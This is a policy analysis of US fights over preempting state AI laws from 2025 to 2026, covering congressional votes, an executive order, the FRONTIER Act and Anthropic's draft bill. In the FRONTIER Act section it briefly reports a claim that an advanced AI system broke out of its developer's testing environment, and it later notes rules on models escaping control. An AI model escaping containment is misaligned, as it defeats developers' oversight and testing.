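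Other senators treated the vote as a defeat for the rich. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said Congress would not sell out children and communities "to pad the pockets of Big Tech billionaires" (Nextgov/FCW, *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, 2025).

Cruz tried to cast the fight as partisan. According to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, he blamed China, California governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", but didn't mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed him. Republican voters might have come to see state AI laws as a Democratic cause if they had heard only his version, but they were also hearing from Bannon, Greene and Hawley.

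### The defense bill

Republicans were trying again within five months, which suggests that few of them had given up on preemption in July. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on November 19 that they were circulating new language that they planned to attach to the annual defense bill.

A defense bill normally needs 60 Senate votes, so this route required votes from at least seven Democrats as well as every Republican. Supporters of preemption hoped that Democrats would accept it to fund the military. But Democrats had seen from July's vote that preemption was unpopular, and they had little reason to help pass it.

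Greene objected again, this time before the vote. She wrote that there should not be "a moratorium on states rights for AI", according to Semafor. Florida governor Ron DeSantis, who ran against Trump for the 2024 Republican presidential nomination, said that taking AI regulation away from the states was a subsidy to Big Tech. He said it would stop states from protecting children from predatory AI products and from dealing with data centers' use of power and water. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said that the AI industry "controls this White House".

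The industry had begun to answer these objections. In an advertising campaign described by Semafor, the nonprofit arm of an industry super PAC said that Congress should set national AI standards to protect children, jobs and intellectual property. The moratorium's supporters had mostly talked about innovation and China, whereas the new advertisements appealed to concerns that had helped defeat it.

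They came too late for the defense bill, whose text congressional leaders released on December 7 without preemption. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter from a coalition of advocacy groups, attributes the omission to a revolt by state legislators, attorneys general and the public. The coalition had campaigned against preemption, so it had an interest in describing the result as a popular victory. The need for Democratic votes may have mattered at least as much.

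### The president acts without Congress

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 four days later. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its two main tools:

- The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to part of the federal broadband program's money.

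The broadband threat resembled Cruz's plan from June. This time no senator had to vote for it.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the president "does not have the authority" to eliminate state laws. That is true, but the order could still work if states weaken their laws to keep their broadband money or avoid lawsuits.

Colorado may be an example. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, both sued over the state's 2024 law on AI discrimination. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably added pressure, but they may not have been the main cause, since Colorado's legislature had already amended the law.

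On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for the law it wanted Congress to pass. The framework called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which answered the complaint that the administration wanted to remove state rules without replacing them. Critics thought the replacement was too weak, and EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

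Two weeks earlier, the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) had also objected to preemption, calling it "a brazen attempt to silence local voices" and asking House Democrats to write rules that empowered workers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, joined the effort in July by asking for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC answered that the agency had no power to preempt state law. A policy statement is mostly an agency's reading of the law, so a judge could disagree with the FTC.

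### Three years of preemption in exchange for audits

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to reach a compromise. On June 4, 2026, they and two more representatives from each party published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people deployed or used AI.

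According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have preempted a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said that safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though the draft didn't distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards that replaced those state laws.

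In exchange, an AI developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to:

- publish its method for judging and managing catastrophic risk
- publish a safety report before releasing a new advanced model
- report serious safety incidents to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation
- undergo audits by independent organizations that the center had licensed

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would have taken place twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft defined catastrophe broadly, as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Many campaigners who worry about extinction are thinking of a much larger catastrophe.

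This was a much better offer than the 2025 moratorium, which had given supporters of AI safety policy nothing, but many of them still rejected it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had already begun advertising against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

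Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) recounts other critics' objections to different parts of the bargain. The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no", calling it a giveaway to the AI industry that gave "free rein to a handful of billionaires". Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the audits because they might expose trade secrets. Public Citizen, a consumer group, doubted that the government had enough staff to enforce any of the rules.

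The co-chairs of the House AI Commission (2026), a Democratic body, also refused to support the draft, so Trahan could not count on her own party's support. They said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

### Where development ends and use begins

Demand Progress organized a coalition of more than 100 groups, including major unions, Common Sense Media and the Alliance for Secure AI. The coalition's letter focused on the distinction between developing AI and using it.

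The coalition concluded that companies could present almost any rule about a model's behavior as a rule about its development. If a state forbade chatbots from helping people make biological weapons, the law would look like a rule about use, which the draft would have allowed. But a company would comply mostly by training its model to refuse, so it could argue in court that the state was regulating development. A company could make the same argument against a law forbidding software that denies loans because of race.

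A state could have answered that the draft preempted only laws "specifically" regulating development, and that a ban on helping terrorists doesn't mention training. A judge might well have agreed. The coalition's better argument was that a state attorney general with a small budget might never start a case that could take years to win.

The coalition also denied that the states had created a confusing patchwork, saying that very few regulatory bills had passed and that legislators had deliberately made them compatible. This claim is hard to compare with Reason's count of nearly 100 AI laws, because a count of every law that mentions AI will include many that place no duties on developers. Even a few state laws may burden a company if they require the same information in different forms.

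### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks collecting complaints, then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their laws protecting minors, their rules for people and businesses that use AI, and their general laws on subjects such as fraud.

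The timing helped the sponsors, because incident reports are easier to defend when an incident is in the news. In a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Republican cosponsor Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and argued that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

The changes won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI developers, had been worried by the June draft. In a press release archived by Capitol Releases, Purser called the new version the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" and singled out the narrower preemption and the audits. Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, also supported the bill, according to another release in the same archive.

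House committees cleared 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Later that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) said the only AI-related measure Congress might pass before the midterms was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

### Who objected, and why

| Round | Opponent of preemption | Reason given |
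| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget bill, 2025 | Greene | States' rights; uncertainty about what AI will be able to do |
| Budget bill, 2025 | 17 Republican governors | States' rights |
| Budget bill, 2025 | Paxton | Children |
| Budget bill, 2025 | Blackburn | Children and artists; hostility to technology companies |
| Budget bill, 2025 | Bannon | Hostility to technology companies |
| Budget bill, 2025 | Markey | Children; hostility to technology companies |
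| Defense bill, 2025 | Greene | States' rights |
| Defense bill, 2025 | DeSantis | Children; hostility to technology companies |
| Defense bill, 2025 | Murphy | Hostility to technology companies |
| Executive order and White House framework, 2025–26 | EPIC | The president's lack of authority over state laws; weak protection |
| Executive order and White House framework, 2025–26 | Congressional Labor Caucus | Workers; local control |
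| Great American AI Act, 2026 | Teachers' and flight attendants' unions | Workers; hostility to technology companies |
| Great American AI Act, 2026 | Americans for Responsible Innovation | States' ability to respond to new harms |
| Great American AI Act, 2026 | Alliance for Secure AI | Catastrophic risk; children |
| Great American AI Act, 2026 | State legislators from both parties | States' rights; children; workers |

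Opponents made some version of the argument for state power in every round, partly because the proposals were about state power and partly because the argument suited people who agreed on little else. Paxton could use it to defend light regulation and Markey to defend strict regulation. People in both parties expressed concern about children and hostility to technology companies almost as often. Objections about jobs became more prominent in 2026, when unions became more involved.

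Catastrophic risk hardly came up in the 2025 fights. Groups that worry about it worked against the moratorium, and Greene came close to raising it when she said nobody knew what AI would be capable of. But the politicians who defeated the moratorium mostly talked about other issues. Catastrophic risk became central in June 2026, when it was one of the sponsors' main reasons for offering preemption.

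Few prominent opponents changed their minds about preemption permanently. Greene voted for the budget bill but said she hadn't known what was in it. Blackburn accepted a compromise and dropped it within days. Cruz, the moratorium's chief sponsor, voted against it without changing his view. Purser's change was more substantial, because the sponsors had changed the bill.

Trahan changed her position the most. In June she proposed to stop states from regulating AI development for three years, and by November she wanted to let them go beyond federal law. She may have done so partly because critics persuaded her, but her party had also just won an election.

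### Congress in December 2026

Democrats won the midterms in November and will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) estimated the morning after the election that they might have 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. No federal law preempts state AI laws in general, and the FRONTIER Act has not become law. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless Congress passes it in the last weeks of the current session.

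Trahan is already rewriting it. On November 19 her office published a summary that calls for "floor preemption", which would override state laws that protect people less than the federal law does but leave stronger ones in place. If the federal law required an audit every year, for example, a state could still require one every six months. The comparison would be harder if a state required fewer but more thorough audits, and Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether such a law was "more protective".

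In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) says the new version would also give evaluators a permanent place inside the largest AI companies and require reports of near misses. It would let the government order a company to fix or pause a dangerous model. She writes that the earlier requirements "once felt like the best we could hope for" from a Republican Congress.

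Obernolte may find a federal floor difficult to accept. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors presented the July bill as a way to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules. A floor would let states add stricter rules, so companies would still have to follow different rules in different places.

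Trump can also veto any bill. By Hashim's figures, Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, also describes the veto as a limit on what the new majority can do.

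Forecasts differ on what Trump would sign. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and thinks the election made Trump more likely to sign it. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto threat to favor light regulation. Hashim and Londono each predict something close to what they would like to happen. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is possible but that the mix of state laws will remain.

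If Congress and Trump can't agree, California, New York and Illinois will keep their AI safety laws. Trahan describes Illinois's requirement for annual independent safety audits as the first in the country. AI companies that dislike these laws now have more reason to bargain, because they can't expect a friendlier Congress before 2029. The companies' main hope of removing state laws without Democratic votes is the Justice Department's lawsuits.

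## What divides supporters of AI regulation when they write rules

The table divides a 100-member Senate into four imaginary groups and gives each group an imaginary score for four AI proposals. Senators vote for a proposal if their group's score is positive and against it if the score is negative.

| Proposal | Labor Democrats (35 seats) | Safety-minded members (15) | Populist Republicans (15) | Business Republicans (35) | Votes in favor |
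| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preemption of state AI laws | −2 | −1 | −2 | +3 | 35 |
| Expert agency that licenses AI models | +1 | +3 | −2 | −3 | 50 |
| Data center pause | +2 | −1 | +1 | −3 | 50 |
| Liability for chatbots that harm children | +2 | +1 | +2 | −1 | 65 |

Preemption loses 65 to 35. The 65 senators who oppose it all want some AI regulation, but only chatbot liability gets the 60 votes needed to pass. A licensing agency and a data center pause each get 50. Populist Republicans reject the agency because it would put experts in charge, and safety-minded members reject the pause because they would rather regulate dangerous models than data centers.

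A coalition that forms to block a measure can be large and still agree on very little else. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but 17 months later Congress hadn't passed an AI safety law.

The three groups could get more by trading votes. If one bill contained the licensing agency, the pause and chatbot liability, and senators added up their scores for each part, labor Democrats would score it +5, safety-minded members +3 and populist Republicans +1. The bill would get 65 votes, even though two of its three parts would fail alone.

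The deal would be fragile, though. Populist Republicans would like the bill better without the licensing agency, so they might join business Republicans in voting for an amendment to remove it. The vote would tie 50–50, and the vice president could break the tie. If the amendment passed, the safety-minded members' score for the rest of the bill would fall to zero, and they would have no reason to vote for it.

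Another possible bargain is to accept preemption in exchange for the licensing agency. Labor Democrats would end up at −1, populist Republicans at −4 and business Republicans at zero, so only the safety-minded members would gain. The Great American AI Act offered a milder version of this bargain. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far, but union leaders rejected it outright.

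Senators' preferences change depending on how a bill's sponsors describe the problem, what the bill requires people to do, and who supports it.

### What turned state AI bills partisan

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how state legislators handled AI between 2019 and 2022. They identify four triggers that can make a new issue partisan:

- the definition of the problem
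- the policy tool
- the stakeholders who take part
- the policy area to which legislators attach the issue

A survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. The two parties agreed on general questions. Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. The parties were also about equally likely to support requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products.

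Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about which policy tools to use. Among Democrats, 67 percent chose formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, while most other respondents preferred softer oversight. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive of giving government more AI expertise and capacity, which a licensing agency would need.

The survey's response rate was only about 2 percent, and legislators who answer an email about AI may be unusually interested in it. Nobody from California or Texas took part. The data end in 2022, so they can't show how legislators reacted to ChatGPT's success or to the lobbying that followed. The four case studies are more useful than the percentages because they show what happened to particular bills.

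In 2019, a Republican legislator in Idaho proposed a bill on software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, and the bill narrowly got out of committee. Its sponsor then dropped the bias requirement but kept one that let the public inspect how the software worked. The legislature passed this version unanimously.

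The bill's most active supporter was a trade group for bail insurers, which lose business when judges release people without bail. In Andreessen's terms, the insurers were bootleggers, since they wanted to restrain a competitor. Their interest didn't make the transparency rule bad, and their support probably helped a conservative legislature accept regulation.

In 2019 Illinois passed a law, with support from both parties, that required employers to tell job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, legislators considered a bill that required companies to report the race of applicants and hires if they relied on AI alone to choose people for in-person interviews. It also passed, but a small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

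In 2021, Colorado's legislature considered a bill on AI in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations opposed the bill or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, the legislature considered a stricter measure, a pause on new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. Six academics supported it, two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for it.

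The academics may have persuaded those Republicans, but the second bill also restricted the government instead of private insurers, and it covered schools as well as the police. The two bills differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference mattered most. Jacobson and colleagues also chose only bills that became law, so their cases can't show which triggers make a bill fail.

They call some of the agreement they found "pseudo-consensus". A Democrat may accept a weak notice requirement as a first step toward stronger rules, while a Republican may accept it to avoid them. The two then disagree as soon as somebody proposes the next step. A more recent bill from Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Mark Warner, which according to Understanding AI would track job losses from AI, may have the same weakness. Both senators can want the figures without agreeing on what to do if the losses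 are large.

### The data center bill

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, would ban building data centers until Congress passed broader AI legislation. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, that legislation would have to ensure that AI is "safe and effective", redistribute its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity or utility prices. The bill would also greatly expand export controls, partly to keep AI development from moving to countries with weaker rules.

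The bill's policy area could attract bipartisan support, because data centers have local opponents in both parties. The other three triggers all make a partisan fight more likely. Sharing out the gains from AI is a familiar left-wing aim, so a Republican worried about electricity costs would have to vote for redistribution too. A national construction ban is about as strict as a policy tool can be. The bill's sponsors are two of the most famous left-wing politicians in the country, which gives Republican voters a clear party cue.

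When asked about the bill, Hawley said its sponsors were getting at "the real concern people have". The remark was sympathetic but didn't commit him to voting for the bill.

Nat Purser, who later praised the FRONTIER Act, called the data center bill a "progressive policy grab bag" that applied one unwieldy solution to many separate problems. Shakeel Hashim, who quoted her in Transformer, complained that the bill never defined "safe" or "effective". Without those definitions, supporters of the bill's pause could disagree about when to end it. A homeowner who opposes a data center next door might be happy for the pause to last forever. A union might be ready to lift it once workers had a share of the profits, while a safety advocate might still be waiting for a reliable test for dangerous models.

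Hashim also thought the export controls were at best a stopgap, because the bill had no plan for reaching an international treaty. Companies were already building abroad. Understanding AI notes that in July 2025 OpenAI announced a large data center in the United Arab Emirates.

The sponsors had little reason to refine the text, since Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. One forecaster put the bill's chance of passing at "less than zero". The bill could still rally supporters, because it would immediately give local opponents what they want and give everyone else leverage over AI companies, which would need Congress to act before they could build again. This is the vote-trading deal from the imaginary Senate, and it is weak for the same reason, which is that each ally would prefer a version without somebody else's demands.

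### Junior partners

Hashim argued that traditional AI safety concerns were "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. He relied partly on the policy writer Anton Leicht, who observed that environmental and labor groups "have bigger lobbies and bigger constituencies than catastrophic risks". Leicht expects safety advocates to lose when the partners have to choose between their aims.

At the launch of the data center bill, Sanders talked at length about human extinction, but when Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential", she meant immigration raids, deepfakes and electricity costs. Hashim expected her to succeed Sanders as leader of the populist left and wondered whether concern about catastrophe would continue under her. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, had accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people who were more committed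 to a pause.

Some safety advocates have been just as unhappy with the left. In February 2026, PauseAI organized a protest in Britain with the left-leaning group Pull the Plug. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears that AI could cause human extinction, wrote afterward that most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and that the event felt like a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". Understanding AI reports that he was willing to work with people he disagreed with but didn't think Pull the Plug was cooperating.

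Water use is the most common reason local opponents give for fighting data centers, but some safety advocates think the concern is greatly exaggerated. Understanding AI agrees with them, saying that data centers use little water compared with factories, farms or leisure. A safety campaigner who publicly corrects an ally about water may lose the ally, but if she repeats the claim to please them, she may lose credibility when she talks about biological weapons, a subject on which voters have to take her word.

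In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht also argued against any mass campaign, warning that safety advocates were "summoning spirits" they couldn't control and would make the policy debate worse. His warning fits the experience of other anti-elite alliances, such as the one between MAHA activists and the administration, who quarreled over glyphosate.

The best reply is that safety advocates may have no other route to influence. Hashim criticized the data center bill, but he also thought it was "optimistic, if not naive" to expect strong technocratic rules in the current political climate. He suggested that populism might be the only way for concerns about extinction to be heard. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay on an online forum popular with safety researchers, asks people who want to avoid electoral politics how they expect strict regulation to pass without a political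 movement behind it. The question is fair because the strictest proposals would cost some of the world's richest companies a lot of money.

A reader who publishes the journal *One Thousand Means* argued in reply to Transformer that Sanders can warn about extinction to people who would dismiss the same warning from an AI executive. Nobody suspects him of advertising big technology companies, the reader wrote, and his interest in electricity and the environment makes him sound sincere to those people. The reader therefore advised safety advocates to support some of the populist left's demands in exchange for its trust.

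Whether the left would return the favor depends on its partner's bargaining power. Even a small partner can demand something in return, but only if it is willing to let the proposal fail. In the imaginary Senate, labor Democrats and populist Republicans have only 50 votes for chatbot liability, so they need the 15 safety-minded members. But those members like the proposal too, so a threat to vote against it wouldn't be very believable.

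Unions can more easily give up on a bill because they have other ways to restrain AI. After the Hollywood strikes of 2023, actors won control over digital copies of themselves and studios agreed not to replace writers with AI, all without a new law. Safety advocates need legislation more because they can't negotiate a contract that protects everyone from a pandemic.

Their one advantage is a clearer idea of what they want from Congress. Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, probably couldn't give a clear answer if asked what AI policy should be. A partner with finished text can have a lot of influence over allies who don't have their own. Some unions have endorsed such text, as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA did with SB 1047.

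### The rules that passed

Some AI rules did become law in 2025, with help from people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

California enacted SB 53 a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener dropped the earlier bill's outside audits and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models but kept its disclosure rules. Supporters who feared a catastrophe could treat the law as a first step, and Newsom could sign it because it followed the advice of experts he had chosen. Anthropic, which already published its safety plans, could support it too. They all agreed that the public should know what the companies were doing, and the law didn't require them to settle when the government should stop a company.

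New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's SB 53, although it gave developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The legislature and the governor agreed on disclosure more easily than on a release ban, as the Illinois and Idaho cases would suggest.

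Some people support both this kind of technical law and populist ones. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Micah Lasher, a co-sponsor of RAISE, also favors a data center pause.

The federal Take It Down Act had much broader support. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored it, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Online platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law's supporters agreed that publishing these images was abuse and that victims should have a quick remedy. Cruz held that view while also proposing, in the month Trump signed the act, to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

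The act avoided several of the issues that usually divide supporters of AI regulation. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule, so Congress didn't have to create a new body of experts. The act mostly burdens the people who post images and the platforms that host them, and leaves the makers of image generators largely alone. Some civil liberties groups objected that people could misuse removal requests to censor lawful material, but that objection didn't divide the parties.

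Republican states have also passed rules to protect children. A 2025 Texas law forbids distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing sexual images of children, or intentionally distributing a chatbot that talks about sex while imitating a child. It also bans AI deliberately designed to encourage suicide. Conservatives who dislike business regulation could support the law because it punishes conduct that almost everyone considers wrong. But the law requires intent, which makes it less useful to parents like the Raines, because a company can build a chatbot that harms a teenager without meaning to.

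A Republican legislator who asks AI developers for more than this may meet more resistance from his own party's leaders. The advocacy group Encode AI reports that the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, to drop his AI transparency bill. The administration has been more open to protections for children, which it put first in its proposed framework for a national AI law.

Agreement on protecting children also extends to officials who enforce the law. The attorneys general of 44 states endorsed a 2024 bill to create a federal commission on preventing the use of AI in child exploitation, according to Understanding AI. A study commission is about the mildest measure available, so fewer of them might support strict liability.

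These laws give safety advocates a chance to work with conservatives, and a liability rule for chatbots could make developers more careful in general. But they don't replace testing for catastrophic risk, because a company could obey every child-protection law in Texas and still release a model that helps terrorists make a virus.

Even child safety groups with the same aim have split over whether to take money from AI companies. Transformer reported in April 2026 that several had left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition after realizing that OpenAI was funding it. In the same period, Common Sense Media was asking OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for $10 million a year to fund an institute on children and AI.

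### Anthropic's draft bill

Safety advocates had a similar argument over Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. The company had worked with them for years, but many thought the draft protected Anthropic better than it protected the public.

The draft sets no standards for its outside evaluators and doesn't require them to be licensed. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Even if prices were equal, a developer would have an obvious reason to choose a lenient evaluator over a strict one. The draft would also never let the Commerce Department set stricter standards, so improving the system would take another act of Congress.

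The department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model. The judge would decide "without deference" to either the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, pointed out that the draft didn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A careful judge would presumably consider it anyway, but a developer's lawyers could exploit the omission.

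The draft would also override SB 53, RAISE and a similar law in Illinois, while sparing state laws on child safety and civil rights. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, writes that no federal official or agency could suspend a model outside this court procedure. Hashim reports that the draft aimed to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin said the text made him "viscerally angry".

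Hashim credited the draft with some improvements over the FRONTIER Act. He thought its rules on protecting AI companies from theft and sabotage were good, and it dealt with models that escape their developers' control and with AI that automates AI research. But he believed its weaknesses outweighed these improvements.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the company in a long reply. He said congressional offices had wanted to know what Anthropic's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything the company hoped to see in law. He then answered the main criticisms, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*:

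- **Preemption.** Congress should override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong national standard. Some members of Congress won't vote for a bill that leaves state laws alone, so a realistic draft has to address preemption. Anthropic would rewrite the text to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.
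- **Blocking models.** The government should be able to act quickly in an emergency, but the power to halt a model is large and needs protection against abuse.
- **The definition of catastrophe.** The draft's thresholds came from California law, and it was probably time to reconsider them.

Cimino had a point about abuse, since a president could use the power to block models against a company he disliked. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply chain risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had supported SB 1047, accepted that officials might abuse the power but thought the government should still be able to stop a model first and argue about it in court afterward. He noted that the government had in effect already done this to Anthropic's model Fable 5, without a proper procedure. A formal process with a quick appeal would be better for the public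 and probably for Anthropic too.

In the later post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. The imaginary Senate helps explain how a safety advocate could reach this view. Its safety-minded members would accept preemption in exchange for a licensing agency, because they lose one point from preemption and gain three from the agency. If they were offered weak evaluators instead, and these were worth less than one point to them, they would do better to keep the state laws.

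Cimino's argument about what Congress would accept also soon became outdated. It was reasonable in October, when Republicans controlled both chambers, but Democrats won both the following month and could ask for more.

A company that would have to obey a rule can give legislators useful evidence that the rule is practical, as Anthropic did when it endorsed SB 53. Anthropic's own draft of a rule is much weaker evidence that the rule is strict enough, since the company would benefit from a lenient one.

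### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, yet "races to build it first". They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes an announcement in which the center accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages while warning the public about it. The center also said that Anthropic had in February dropped its commitments to pause development on its own if its models became too dangerous, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

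More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included safety campaigners such as Nate Soares, critics of the safety movement such as the philosopher Émile Torres, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Joe Allen, who considers the AI project blasphemous, also signed. Some signers had business reasons to dislike Anthropic, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded its rival xAI and now runs River AI.

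"People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," said Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center. Ambiguous wording helped them sign the same text. The text accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which Soares could read as a complaint that the company wanted rules that were too weak and Verdon could read as a complaint about regulatory capture.

The signers are an unusually pure blocking coalition. They want the public to reject Anthropic's attempt to gain power, but in their statement they don't propose a law or say what Anthropic should do instead. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, Soares would want its competitors to stop too, while Verdon would want them to speed up.

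The statement also doesn't show that Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI or Google. Its introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing toward superintelligence too, and singles out Anthropic because Anthropic presents itself as the safe choice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a stronger claim in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), telling Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". He was reporting other researchers' beliefs, and didn't say how many held them.

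Anthropic's public defense has been less specific than the charges against it. Ten days after the statement, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company was trying to create a "race to the top" by showing that careful development can succeed commercially and making its competitors compete on safety. Two months earlier, in reply to a researcher who had resigned in protest, Anthropic had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that it also cited its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

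The race to the top depends on Anthropic staying near the front, because competitors have little reason to copy a company that has fallen behind. A defender could add that one company pausing alone would achieve little, and that Anthropic, as Transformer reported, called in June 2026 for the world to be able "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Critics can answer that any company in a race could use the same reasoning to keep going, and that Anthropic's draft bill four months later would have made it hard for the government to stop even one dangerous model. Cimino said this was because some of the company's newer ideas about slowing development weren't yet ready to become law.

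## AI money and data centers in the 2026 midterm elections

Anthropic and the president of OpenAI funded rival political networks in the 2026 midterm elections. Both networks work through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. A third camp, hostile to AI companies in general, tried to turn voters against candidates who had benefited from AI money.

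### Who paid

Leading the Future, the biggest network, started in August 2025. According to Gizmodo, its first backers included the AI search company Perplexity, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir. According to Gage, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have since given $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna have together given $25 million. Like the rest of the tech right, these donors want light federal rules in place of state ones. The network has an arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. An allied conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, also supports Republicans.

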